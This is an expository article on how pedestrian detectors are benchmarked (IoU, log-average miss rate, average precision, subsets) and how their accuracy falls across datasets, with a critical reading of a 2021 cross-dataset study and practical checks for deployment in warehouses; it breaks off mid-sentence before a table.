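# How pedestrian detectors lose accuracy on new data, and what that means for using one in a new factory or warehouse

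## Pedestrian detectors, their benchmarks and how they are scored

A pedestrian detector is a program that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Detectors are used in some carmakers' safety systems, in video surveillance and on robots. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are public sets of images where annotators have marked the people, so anyone can count how many people a detector found and how many it missed. The best-known pedestrian benchmarks show city streets filmed from a moving car.

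A published miss rate of 5% on one of these street rankings does not mean that a detector would miss one worker in twenty when mounted on a forklift or under a warehouse ceiling. It does not even mean that the detector misses one pedestrian in twenty on the street. The score also tends to get worse on images from elsewhere. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that the error of several detectors more than doubled on a street dataset they had not been trained on.

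### What counts as finding a person

*From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*, a survey by Cao, Pang and colleagues (2020), describes the three steps most detectors follow. First, the detector proposes boxes where a person might be. It then classifies each box as person or background, scores it, and usually adjusts its edges for a closer fit. Several boxes often land on the same person, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. When two people stand close together, this step can delete the box of one of them.

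The scoring software then compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Pedestrian benchmarks usually require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) justifies this threshold by how much a walking body changes shape. The threshold is lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still pass, which is 13 pixels for a person 40 pixels wide.

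Each labelled person can match only one box. If two boxes pass the test for the same person, the one with the higher score is the detection and the other is a false positive. A box that falls just short of 0.5 counts as two errors, a missed person and a false positive. A badly placed box might still be good enough for a forklift that only has to stop when somebody is there, so some benchmark misses would probably be harmless in use.

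### Miss rate, false positives and the nine-point average

Somebody has to decide how high a confidence score must be before a box counts. For any such threshold there are two numbers to look at:

- miss rate = missed people ÷ all labelled people
- false positives per image (FPPI) = boxes that match nobody ÷ number of images

Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, so the miss rate falls and the number of false positives per image (FPPI) rises. The right balance depends on the use. Braun and colleagues remark that driver-assistance systems can tolerate a correct detection rate of about 90% as long as false alarms are essentially zero, because there is still a driver.

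Until 2009, researchers counted false positives per window, meaning per candidate patch of an image. They then switched to counting them per image, and *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) reports that this change showed some early detectors to be weaker than people had thought.

To rank detectors, benchmarks reduce the whole trade-off to one figure, the log-average miss rate, written MR⁻². The software reads off the miss rate at nine FPPI values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and takes the geometric mean:

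MR⁻² = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the nine miss rates, and lower is better. The −2 refers to the bottom of the range, 10⁻². Take an invented detector with these results:

| FPPI | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

The nine natural logarithms add up to −19.43. Divided by nine that is −2.159, and exp(−2.159) is 0.115, so the detector's MR⁻² is 11.5%.

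But whoever installs this detector has to pick one threshold. At the strictest setting in the table it misses 30 labelled people in 100, and at the loosest it misses 4. A second detector that missed 11.5% at all nine points would have the same MR⁻², but it would miss far fewer people where false alarms must be rare and nearly three times as many where they can be tolerated. Even 0.01 FPPI means about six false boxes a minute on a camera that processes ten images a second.

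Because MR⁻² is a geometric mean, it also falls more when the same improvement comes where the miss rate is already low. Lowering the last value in the table from 4% to 0.4% reduces MR⁻² from 11.5% to 8.9%, while lowering the first value by the same 3.6 points, from 30% to 26.4%, reduces it only to 11.4%. Each change means the detector finds the same number of extra people at the setting where the miss rate fell.

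A detector's MR⁻² can be much higher than the share of people it misses. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested a general detector on its images of crowds, where the task was to box the visible part of each body. The detector's recall, the share of labelled people it found, was 91.5%, but its MR⁻² was 55.9%. Recall usually counts all the detector's boxes, including those with low confidence scores, while MR⁻² allows at most one false box per image, which is a strict limit when each image contains more than twenty people.

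So the figure should be reported with the name of its benchmark. The detector in *PedHunter* (2019) scored 2.31% on Caltech, 8.32% on CityPersons and 39.5% on CrowdHuman (all three datasets are described below). For *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), domain experts marked the pedestrians in Caltech's test images, working from one frame at a time as a detector has to. Hasan and colleagues give the experts' score as 0.88%.

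A half-point lead for one detector over another in a published table may also be luck. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained each of four designs eleven times on CityPersons, changing only the random starting values. One design scored 10.9% in its best run and 11.6% on average.

### Average precision

The other common score is average precision (AP), where higher is better. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. As the threshold drops, recall rises and precision usually falls, and AP is the area under the curve that this traces. Braun and colleagues compute it at eleven recall levels r, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

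AP = (1 ÷ 11) × the sum, over the eleven levels, of the best precision at any threshold where recall is at least r

Two AP figures are comparable only if they use the same overlap rule. The 2018 WIDER challenge averaged AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. *WIDER Face and Pedestrian Challenge 2018* (Loy, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning pedestrian entry reached 69.68%. Much of the shortfall from 100% may come from slightly inaccurate boxes, since at 0.95 almost any shift makes a box fail the overlap test.

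Precision also depends on how many people there are to find. In a warehouse aisle that is empty most of the day, a detector with very few false alarms can still have poor precision because it makes so few correct detections. FPPI is the number of false alarms per image, so it avoids this problem and is more useful for a quiet site.

### Whom the score leaves out

Benchmarks rarely score every person in the images. They define subsets by the height of the person's box in pixels and by how much of the body is visible, and the headline figure is nearly always for the subset called "Reasonable". These are the limits that Hasan and colleagues use:

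| Subset | Height in pixels | Visible share of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 50 or more | 65% or more |
| Small | 50 to 75 | 65% or more |
| Heavy (occlusion) | 50 or more | 20% to 65% |
| All | 20 or more | 20% or more |

For CityPersons, they extend Heavy to include people with no visible part. EuroCity Persons uses the same names but defines them differently. Its "Reasonable" subset includes people at least 40 pixels tall who are less than 40% hidden. Two "Reasonable" scores can therefore refer to different sets of people.

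The software ignores anyone outside the chosen subset, so finding or missing them doesn't affect a detector's score. On the EuroCity Persons leaderboard, which TU Delft hosts, the best daytime entry has an MR⁻² of 4.2% on Reasonable, 9.5% on small people and 21.6% on people between 40% and 80% hidden. The detector and images are the same each time, so the fivefold difference in error comes from which people are counted.

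The height limit is in effect a distance limit that depends on the camera. A person's height in pixels is roughly H × f ÷ d, where H is their real height, f the focal length in pixels and d the distance. For the Caltech camera, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues calculate this in *Pedestrian Detection* as 1,800 ÷ d for someone 1.8 m tall, so 50 pixels corresponds to 36 m. In the sharper CityPersons images, Feifel and colleagues put a person 22 m away at about 190 pixels, which places the 50-pixel limit at roughly 80 m. With a wide-angle warehouse camera that had a focal length of 500 pixels, a 1.8 m person would be 50 pixels tall at 18 m. Farther away, they would appear smaller than anyone included in the "Reasonable" score.

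The exclusion of occluded pedestrians is the bigger problem for industrial use. Dollár and colleagues found that more than 70% of pedestrians in the Caltech footage were partly hidden in at least one frame, usually with their feet covered and their head in view. A worker behind a pallet or conveyor is hidden in much the same way.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) also ignores cyclists, seated people and anyone in an unusual posture when scoring detectors, and EuroCity Persons ignores people who are sitting, lying or behind glass. On a factory floor, these exclusions would cover the driver on a truck, the picker crouching at the lowest shelf and the person who has fallen. A "Reasonable" score therefore doesn't measure how well a detector finds them.

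"Reasonable" can even exclude the person nearest the vehicle, as Feifel and colleagues show with a street scene in which it leaves out a pedestrian directly in front of the car. They rescored their 44 detectors on clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, close enough to matter to a car braking from 30 km/h. The design that came last on "Reasonable" came second on these near people, with an average of 4.5%, though the margins of error overlapped heavily. Near people are easier to detect, which helps a forklift, but the usual ranking mostly reflects how well detectors find people farther away.

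### Five datasets

Five datasets recur in the evidence on how detectors travel. The counts below are for the training images and follow Hasan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Place | Camera | Images | People per image | Unique people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Greater Los Angeles | On a car, 640 × 480 pixels | 42,782 | 0.32 | 1,273 |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | On a car, 2048 × 1024 | 2,975 | 6.47 | 19,238 |
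| EuroCity Persons (daytime) | 31 cities in 12 European countries | On a car, 1920 × 1024 | 21,795 | 9.2 (about 4.6 by the dataset's own totals) | 201,323 |
| CrowdHuman | Web photos, more than 40 cities | Many | 15,000 | 22.64 | 339,565 |
| Wider Pedestrian (2019) | Streets and surveillance sites | Fixed cameras and cars | 90,000 | 3.2 | 287,131 |

Caltech is video, so the same person appears in many frames, and its 13,674 boxes show only 1,273 different people. Shao and colleagues found people in only 18.3% of its training images. Zhang and colleagues report 1.4 people per image for Caltech instead of 0.32. Most of the difference probably comes from about 50,000 regions that the scoring ignores, since adding them to the labelled people gives about 1.5 per image.

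The EuroCity Persons density looks too high, because Braun and colleagues count 183,182 pedestrians in 40,219 daytime images, about 4.6 per image, and single out Lyon as very crowded at 9.5. For every dataset except Caltech, "unique people" is the number of boxes, which is an upper limit on the number of different people. In EuroCity Persons, for example, which takes one frame every four seconds, someone waiting at a traffic light can appear twice.

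CrowdHuman was designed to show crowded scenes. Shao and colleagues searched Google for images using about 150 phrases, such as "friends at a party", and discarded those with few people or little overlap between them. Wider Pedestrian combines images from surveillance cameras and cars, but its contents vary by edition. The 2018 release that Loy and colleagues describe had 20,000 images, split evenly between the two sources. Its surveillance images are the closest match in the five datasets to the view from a camera under a warehouse ceiling. Wider Pedestrian is a different dataset from WiderPerson.

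Annotators also drew boxes differently for different datasets. For CityPersons, they drew a line from the top of the head to between the feet, and software made every box 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. For EuroCity Persons, they drew boxes out to the outermost parts of the body. A person 100 pixels tall with arms spread to 85 pixels would get a box 41 pixels wide under the CityPersons rule and 85 pixels wide under the EuroCity Persons rule. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.48, so a detector that had learned the CityPersons rule perfectly would fail the match under the EuroCity Persons rule.

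Researchers write a cross-dataset test as A→B, meaning that they train the detector only on the training images of A and score it on the test or validation images of B. In CityPersons→Caltech, the detector is trained on images from German and neighbouring cities and tested on images from Los Angeles. Caltech→Caltech is an ordinary within-dataset test, which uses different Caltech images for training and testing. Hasan and colleagues use the arrow this way but also, in the same paper, to show training order. In a column of training data, "CrowdHuman→ECP" means that they trained first on CrowdHuman and then further on EuroCity Persons, and they name the test set separately. A plus sign there means that they merged the datasets before training.

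## How to read a cross-dataset test, and what the main study found

An MR⁻² of 8.8% on CityPersons→Caltech could be a good score on hard images or a poor one on easy images. To tell which, the tester needs a second detector to compare it with, so a complete cross-dataset test has four steps:

1. Train a detector on the training images of dataset A.
2. Freeze it. From here on, neither its weights nor its settings change.
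3. Run it on the test images of dataset B and score it against B's labels.
4. Train the same design on B's own training images and score it on the same test images.

The detector from step 4 is the control. Both detectors have the same design and face the same people in the same images, so the gap between their scores shows what the first one lost by not having trained on B. For miss rates, a ratio is easy to read:

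loss ratio = MR⁻² of A→B ÷ MR⁻² of B→B

A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means twice the error.

### Why A→A is the wrong comparison

The control is needed because the detector's new score (A→B) and its old one (A→A) come from different test images, and some datasets are easier than others.

Take Cascade R-CNN, a general detector that Hasan and colleagues trained on CityPersons. It scored 11.2% on CityPersons and 8.8% on Caltech, so it seems to have improved by moving from Germany to Los Angeles. The same design trained on Caltech, however, scored 6.2% on those Los Angeles images. The apparent improvement splits into two parts:

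(A→B) − (A→A) = [(A→B) − (B→B)] + [(B→B) − (A→A)]

8.8 − 11.2 = (8.8 − 6.2) + (6.2 − 11.2)

−2.4 = 2.6 − 5.0

The detector lost 2.6 points by not having trained on Caltech. But Caltech is the easier benchmark by 5.0 points, so the detector appears to improve there. In the other direction, comparing one detector's scores on the two datasets exaggerates the loss. Cascade R-CNN trained on Caltech has an error of 6.2% on Caltech and 36.5% on CityPersons, nearly six times as high. But its error on CityPersons is only 3.3 times the 11.2% that the same model gets when trained on CityPersons, which is the proper control.

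The same problem appears in the paper that made cross-dataset tests widely known, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on each of six general photo datasets to tell image crops of people from crops of anything else. They then reported how far each classifier's average precision fell between its own dataset and the other five. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photos, scored 56.3 on PASCAL and averaged 59.8 on the others, a "drop" of −6%. In the same table, classifiers trained and tested on each of those other five datasets averaged 74.1, so the PASCAL classifier scored about 19% lower than classifiers trained on the datasets it was tested on.

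Torralba and Efros's figure is sound for the six datasets as a group. The average for people was 71.1 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 45.6 when they did not, a fall of 36%. That average uses each dataset equally often for training and for testing, so differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out.

The control also has limits. Torralba and Efros gave every classifier the same number of training examples, 100 people and 1,000 other crops. Hasan and colleagues used each dataset whole, and Caltech shows far fewer different people than CityPersons. A detector trained on Caltech therefore loses accuracy both because its training set is less varied and because the streets are unfamiliar, and the loss ratio doesn't separate the two effects. This hardly matters to a buyer who wants to know whether a finished detector will work somewhere else, but it matters if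 the ratio is used to argue that Los Angeles looks very different from Frankfurt.

Even a well-controlled cross-dataset MR⁻² doesn't show whether an existing confidence threshold will still work at a new site. The scoring software finds the nine FPPI points by trying every threshold on dataset B itself, but an installer usually starts with a threshold chosen elsewhere. If the detector gives higher scores to background objects at the new site, that threshold will produce more false alarms than it used to.

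### Tests that only look like cross-dataset tests

Some published results are labeled as cross-dataset tests, or written with the same arrow, even though the detector also trained on the target data. Further training of an already trained detector on new data is called fine-tuning. In *CityPersons*, Zhang and colleagues write "CityPersons→Caltech" for a detector that trained on CityPersons and then on Caltech. Its error on Caltech was 9.2%, compared with 21.18% for their detector that trained only on CityPersons. Mistaking the 9.2% for the result of a frozen test would therefore understate the error by more than half.

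*When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning* (2024) reports a "cross-dataset transfer" test in which the researchers fine-tuned their detector on PEDRo, a dataset from event cameras, before scoring it on PEDRo. The result shows how well the detector adapts when it can train on labelled images of the new setting, but not how well it would work on the first day at a site that has no labelled images.

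The scores being compared should also use the same labels, since Caltech has an original set and a corrected one. A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on Caltech scored 10.3% against the original labels and 5.8% against the corrected ones. Comparing a cross-dataset score on the original labels with a control score on the corrected ones would nearly double the loss ratio without any change in the detector.

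Most detectors described as "trained only on A" have been trained on other data first. Zhang and colleagues started theirs from a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces an infrared driving dataset called LYNRED-MDS, starts from a detector already trained on COCO, a set of everyday photos in which people are one of the labelled classes. Training on COCO exposes a detector to many boxed people before it trains on A, which probably makes its accuracy drop less on B.

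### From photo collections to pedestrians

Torralba and Efros showed that datasets differ in ways their makers did not intend. When they asked colleagues to match three images from each of twelve datasets to the right dataset, most people in their labs got more than 75% right. Torralba and Efros then trained a classifier on 1,000 images per dataset to identify the dataset from a single image. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A detector can therefore come to depend on whatever makes its training dataset recognisable.

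Omran and colleagues ran similar tests on pedestrian detectors soon after. They trained one detector design separately on INRIA, a small dataset of people in cities, on beaches and in mountains, and on two larger datasets filmed from cars. On Caltech, the version trained on INRIA scored 50.17% and the version trained on Caltech scored 34.81% (lower is better). On ETH, a video dataset that neither version had trained on, the INRIA version did better, with 56.27% against 76.11%. They concluded that a few varied pedestrians make better training data than many similar ones.

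Omran and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors is stable across datasets: designs that did well on Caltech also did well on KITTI, a street dataset from a single city, after training on KITTI. Zhang and colleagues found the same stability with three designs that they retrained on CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues later found what sounds like the opposite, but they used a different test. Neither of the earlier results shows whether the ranking holds when nobody retrains the detectors.

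Zhang and colleagues did run frozen tests, to show the value of their new dataset, CityPersons. They trained Faster R-CNN, a general detector adapted to pedestrians, on Caltech, KITTI and CityPersons in turn and scored each version on six datasets. Three of the test sets, INRIA, ETH and TUD-Brussels, were new to all the versions. The average error on those three was 27.7% after training on CityPersons, 37.4% after Caltech and 40.6% after KITTI. On KITTI, the version trained on CityPersons had an error of 8.67%, close to the control's 8.37%. On CityPersons, the version trained on KITTI had an error of 51.21%, against 12.81% for the control. You can therefore infer little about transfer in one direction from transfer in the other.

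A year later, in the EuroCity Persons paper, Braun and colleagues asked, among other questions, how well detectors trained on their data would do on older datasets. They also did not filter the frames after sampling them, to avoid favouring particular kinds of image. Hasan and colleagues note that these earlier studies mostly used cross-dataset tests to show how much a large new dataset helps. In their own study, they used the tests to evaluate the detectors themselves.

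Benchmarks in other fields now separate training and test data by source. *WILDS* (2020) includes a task where models draw boxes around wheat heads in field photos, with training images from five countries and test images from others. A random split would have put photos of the same fields in both sets.

### The eight detectors

Hasan and colleagues compared eight detectors on Caltech and CityPersons. Five of them are tailored, meaning that researchers had adjusted their designs to pedestrian benchmarks:

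- FRCNN is the adapted Faster R-CNN from the CityPersons paper. Zhang and colleagues had, among other changes, matched its preset box sizes to the heights of Caltech pedestrians and enlarged the input images.
- ALFNet starts from preset boxes and refines them through several predictors in sequence.
- CSP uses no preset boxes and predicts each person's centre point and size.
- PRNet refines its boxes in steps and aims at partly hidden people.
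- BGCNet uses the predicted box to guide the network's filters.

The other three are general detectors. Faster R-CNN (FRCNN) proposes boxes and then classifies them. Cascade R-CNN extends it with several classification stages in a row, each removing harder false positives than the last. "Vanilla" FRCNN is FRCNN without the adjustments for pedestrians.

The detectors also differ in their backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Only two pairs of tailored and general detectors share one. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN both use the modern HRNet, and FRCNN and its vanilla version both use the older VGG-16. In any other comparison of a tailored detector with a general one, the difference may come from the backbone as much as from the tailoring.

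All scores are MR⁻² on the "Reasonable" subset, and Hasan and colleagues state that they used the corrected labels for Caltech. The table groups their results by test set, so each cross-dataset score is next to its control. The ratios are calculated from their scores.

| Detector | Caltech images, trained on Caltech | Caltech images, trained on CityPersons | Ratio | CityPersons images, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons images, trained on Caltech | Ratio |
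|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet (tailored) | 4.1% | 10.2% | 2.5 | 8.8% | 41.4% | 4.7 |
| CSP (tailored) | 5.0% | 12.1% | 2.4 | 11.0% | 43.7% | 4.0 |
| ALFNet (tailored) | 6.1% | 17.8% | 2.9 | 12.0% | 47.3% | 3.9 |
| FRCNN (tailored) | 8.7% | 21.1% | 2.4 | 15.4% | 46.9% | 3.0 |
| PRNet (tailored) | – | 10.7% | – | 10.8% | – | – |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2% | 8.8% | 1.4 | 11.2% | 36.5% | 3.3 |
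| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7% | 11.8% | 1.2 | 16.4% | 40.8% | 2.5 |
| Vanilla FRCNN (general) | 12.2% | 17.6% | 1.4 | 24.1% | 52.4% | 2.2 |

Every detector with a control does worse when trained on the other dataset. On Caltech images, the general detectors have 1.2 to 1.4 times the control's error, while the tailored ones have 2.4 to 2.9 times. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to design choices that fit one benchmark too closely.

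All seven detectors do badly on CityPersons images when trained on Caltech, scoring between 36.5% and 52.4%. The two kinds of detector overlap here too, since FRCNN lost less than Cascade R-CNN in relative terms. In this direction the training data matter more than the design, because even the weakest detector trained on CityPersons, vanilla FRCNN at 24.1%, does far better than the strongest one trained on Caltech, at 36.5%.

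PRNet has no loss ratio because Hasan and colleagues give no result for it after training on Caltech. Its similar miss rates of 10.8% on CityPersons and 10.7% on Caltech aren't evidence of perfect transfer, because this is the A→A comparison again and the two test sets differ in difficulty. Caltech was easier than CityPersons for all seven other designs, so a PRNet trained on Caltech would probably have scored well below 10.7% there.

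### How the ranking changes

Somebody choosing from a leaderboard cares less about the size of the drop than about whether the leader is still the best choice afterwards. These are the places of the seven detectors that have all four scores:

| Place | Caltech→Caltech | CityPersons→Caltech | CityPersons→CityPersons | Caltech→CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BGCNet | Cascade R-CNN | BGCNet | Cascade R-CNN |
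| 2 | CSP | BGCNet | CSP | Faster R-CNN |
| 3 | ALFNet | Faster R-CNN | Cascade R-CNN | BGCNet |
| 4 | Cascade R-CNN | CSP | ALFNet | CSP |
| 5 | FRCNN | Vanilla FRCNN | FRCNN | FRCNN |
| 6 | Faster R-CNN | ALFNet | Faster R-CNN | ALFNet |
| 7 | Vanilla FRCNN | FRCNN | Vanilla FRCNN | Vanilla FRCNN |

BGCNet leads both within-dataset tests, but Cascade R-CNN leads both cross-dataset tests. The two use the same backbone, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. BGCNet beats Cascade R-CNN by 2.4 points on CityPersons but trails it by 1.4 points when both are trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech. ALFNet drops from third place on Caltech to sixth in the cross-dataset test, and Faster R-CNN rises from sixth to third.

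The detector with the lowest loss ratio is not always the best one. Faster R-CNN has the smallest loss on Caltech images, 22%, but it started from a weak score and ends with an error of 11.8%. BGCNet's error more than doubled, but at 10.2% it is still lower. For a detector that must work at a new place, the score there matters most, and the ratio mainly helps to explain that score.

The table also allows a comparison that Hasan and colleagues do not make. Faster R-CNN and vanilla FRCNN have essentially the same general design, but Faster R-CNN has a newer backbone and a component that combines features at several image scales. After training on CityPersons, those upgrades cut the error by 32% on CityPersons and 33% on Caltech. After training on Caltech, they cut it by 20% on Caltech and 22% on CityPersons. In both cases, the improvement was about as large on the other dataset as on the training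 dataset. One pair of detectors is weak evidence, but it suggests that better general components can still help on new data even where adjustments to a benchmark do not.

### The authors' words and their table

Cascade R-CNN's error on Caltech was 6.2% when it was trained on Caltech and 8.8% when it was trained on CityPersons, a 42% increase. Hasan and colleagues call the two results "comparable". The increase is mild next to that of ALFNet, whose error nearly tripled, but two detectors with a 42% difference in error would not be called comparable on a leaderboard.

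The main study reports that Faster R-CNN beats every tailored detector except BGCNet in the cross-dataset test on Caltech. But PRNet also beats it, with 10.7% against 11.8%. Faster R-CNN leads CSP by only 0.3 points, and the table gives a single figure per test with no measure of spread. Results varied by more than 0.3 points when Feifel and colleagues repeated their trainings, so this lead could be luck.

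The main study states that Faster R-CNN outperforms BGCNet across datasets, although its error within a dataset is nearly twice as high. This is true when the detectors are trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, where Faster R-CNN has 40.8% error and BGCNet has 41.4%, but BGCNet wins in the other direction. The study also states that the ranking on CityPersons after training on Caltech is "preserved", apart from vanilla FRCNN. That ranking clearly differs from both within-dataset rankings. It is closest to the ranking for training on CityPersons and testing on Caltech, but even there two pairs of adjacent detectors are swapped.

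The FRCNN row has a more serious problem. Its two cross-dataset scores, 21.1% and 46.9%, are probably copied from Zhang and colleagues, who had published 21.18% and 46.91% four years earlier. Their Caltech scores in that experiment appear to use the original labels, because the control score, 10.27%, equals their score on the original labels. Using that control would make the loss ratio on Caltech 2.1 instead of 2.4. The row's 15.4% on CityPersons matches a faster version of their detector that did not enlarge the images, while the version in their cross-dataset experiment scored 12.81%.

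A possible mismatch in test labels weakens one of the study's arguments. Hasan and colleagues treat one result as direct evidence that tailoring a detector to pedestrians does harm. After training on CityPersons, FRCNN with pedestrian adjustments had an error of 21.1% on Caltech, against 17.6% for the vanilla version. If the first number comes from the original Caltech labels and the second from the corrected ones, the two are not comparable. Corrected labels cut the error of Zhang and colleagues' Caltech-trained detector by more than 40%, and a similar cut here would put the adjusted FRCNN ahead. Even on the published numbers, the adjustments helped when the detectors were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, with an error of 46.9% against 52.4% for the vanilla version.

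The main result does not depend on this row. ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet all lost much more accuracy than the three general detectors on Caltech images, and the comparison of BGCNet with Cascade R-CNN does not have the backbone problem. The table supports the conclusion that these tailored detectors from 2018 to 2020 lost more accuracy than these general ones on one pair of street datasets, but that is not enough to establish a general rule about tailored detectors.

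This pair of datasets is also a fairly easy test, because both show daytime streets from a car and their annotators drew boxes by the same rule. A warehouse ceiling camera would add a different viewpoint, different clothing and usually a different rule for drawing boxes. The ratios in the table don't measure the effect of those differences.

### Later tests

These results are from 2021, and the detectors are older. Hasan and colleagues repeated the table in an extended 2022 paper, adding one row for Cascade R-CNN with a transformer backbone. Several later studies also train on one dataset and test on another, but they differ from the 2021 design in ways that limit what they add.

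*Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) tests detectors that combine colour and thermal images. The researchers trained them on a dataset called KAIST and tested them on ROTX-MP, a set of 1,000 images meant to expose detectors that rely on patterns memorised from training. Four existing detectors reached an average precision of between 3.64 and 36.95, and the researchers' own method reached 70.44. These scores rank the detectors on the same images, but without a control trained on images like those in ROTX-MP, they do not show how much of the low scores comes from the images being hard.

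*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) trained YOLOv7, a fast general detector, on KITTI alone and tested it on BDD100K, a driving dataset that includes night, rain and snow. The detector reached 11.1% average precision, 56.2 points below the in-domain score. Training started from random weights, without the usual pre-training, to isolate the effect of the data, so the drop is probably larger than a user of an ordinary pre-trained detector would see.

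The infrared tests in *Descriptor* also use a single design, a small version of YOLOv8. Models trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them. The researchers call their results preliminary and say that broader conclusions would need other architectures and metrics.

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) followed the frozen procedure most closely in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained Faster R-CNN on each of four datasets and tested it on all four, so every cross-dataset score has its control. The scores are averages over all the object classes that two datasets share, not just people. The direction of each transfer is unclear because the headings of the results table put the training sets in the columns, while the text reads them from the rows. Between BDD100K and Cityscapes,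 whose images CityPersons uses, average precision was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other. Under either reading, the second figure is more than 90% below its control.

Later studies also found that frozen detectors lose accuracy, sometimes nearly all of it, and that the loss can be lopsided. None of these studies runs several current pedestrian detectors through the same frozen test with a control for each, so they don't show whether the newest detectors would rank in the order that Hasan and colleagues found. A supplier who cites the 2021 table for a newer model is extrapolating.

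## Finding out why accuracy falls on new data

A loss ratio shows how much accuracy a detector lost, but not what to fix. People may appear in the new images at a size the detector handles poorly, the annotators may have drawn boxes by a different rule, or the detector may mistake pallet racking for people. Several causes usually act at once, so a useful check changes one thing at a time. Most of the checks below need labelled images from the new site but no retraining.

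### Where in the detector the error starts

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, treat a detector as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Their survey reviews other people's work and has no measurements of its own. They write the chain as

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db

Here x is the image, b the candidate boxes the detector proposes, and y its final boxes. P(b | x) describes which candidates the detector proposes for an image, and P(y | b, x) describes which final boxes it produces from them. If the detector proposes no candidate near a person, it will miss that person however good its classifier is. A detector whose candidates cover only 80% of the people at a new site will therefore miss at least 20% of them.

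A domain shift can give the classifier fewer candidate boxes, many poor ones, or boxes with the wrong position or size. The classifier then has to judge image regions unlike those it trained on, and its confidence scores become less reliable. Non-maximum suppression can add errors, because an overlap threshold chosen on the old data may delete too many or too few boxes on the new data. Detectors without a separate proposal step have the same weakness, since they use a grid of preset boxes or points as candidates.

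Deshmukh and colleagues recommend a separate measurement for each step:

- Proposal recall is the share of labelled people covered by at least one candidate.
- Classification accuracy on true boxes shows how often the classifier is right when testers give it the annotators' boxes instead of its own candidates.
- Box error is the average misplacement of the boxes on people the detector did find.
- Calibration error is the gap between the confidence scores and the share of boxes that are correct.

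Average precision and MR⁻² mix all four, so two detectors with the same score can fail for different reasons.

Someone testing a sealed product sees only its final boxes, but can get a rough idea of why it missed a person by lowering the confidence threshold almost to zero and looking again. If a well-placed box now appears, the detector proposed the person but scored the box too low. If no such box appears, either the detector never proposed the person or non-maximum suppression deleted the box.

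### Anchors and other design choices

Many detectors build their candidates from anchors, which are preset boxes. They work like this:

1. The network turns the image into a coarse grid of features. With a stride of 16, the grid points lie 16 pixels apart.
2. The detector places anchors of several sizes and proportions at every grid point.
3. During training, software compares each anchor with the annotators' boxes. Anchors that overlap a person enough become examples of people, and anchors that overlap nobody become examples of background.
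4. The network learns to score each anchor and to move its edges to fit the person.
5. On a new image, the network scores and adjusts the same anchors, and the best become candidates.

When an anchor and a person's box have the same centre and proportions, their IoU is the square of the ratio of the shorter height to the taller. An 80-pixel person and a 100-pixel anchor have an IoU of 0.8², or 0.64. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the 100-pixel anchor matches people from 71 to 141 pixels tall.

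Faster R-CNN's default anchor sizes double at each step. To fit the detector to Caltech, Zhang and colleagues split the people in the training set into ten equal groups by size and used the eleven group boundaries as anchor sizes. This puts many anchors at small sizes, where Caltech has many people.

On a hypothetical camera, 90% of people are between 50 and 128 pixels tall and the tallest is 480. The two largest anchors are then 128 and 480 pixels. The 128-pixel anchor covers people up to 181 pixels tall and the 480-pixel anchor covers people from 339, so nobody between 181 and 339 pixels matches any anchor. That gap matters little on the original camera, where at most one person in ten is that tall. On a forklift camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, people standing 2.7 to 5 metres away fall in the gap. The network can still stretch an anchor to fit them, but its training included few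 corrections that large, so they are more likely to get a poor box or a low score.

The effect of stride also depends on how large people appear in the image. Zhang and colleagues put the typical Caltech pedestrian at 80 by 40 pixels. With a stride of 16, an anchor of exactly the right size can be 8 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, which reduces the IoU to 0.56. Halving the stride raises this worst case to 0.75. For a person half as tall and half as wide, the worst case is 0.32 with a stride of 16 and 0.56 with a stride of 8.

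Some detectors, including CSP and BGCNet according to Hasan and colleagues, also fix the proportions of the box. Suppose a detector always draws boxes 0.41 times as wide as they are tall, as the CityPersons rule does. If a crouching worker is as wide as they are tall, a box of the right height can have an IoU of at most 0.41, so the benchmark counts a miss even when the box is centred on the worker.

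Zhang and colleagues measured what their adjustments were worth on Caltech, adding one at a time:

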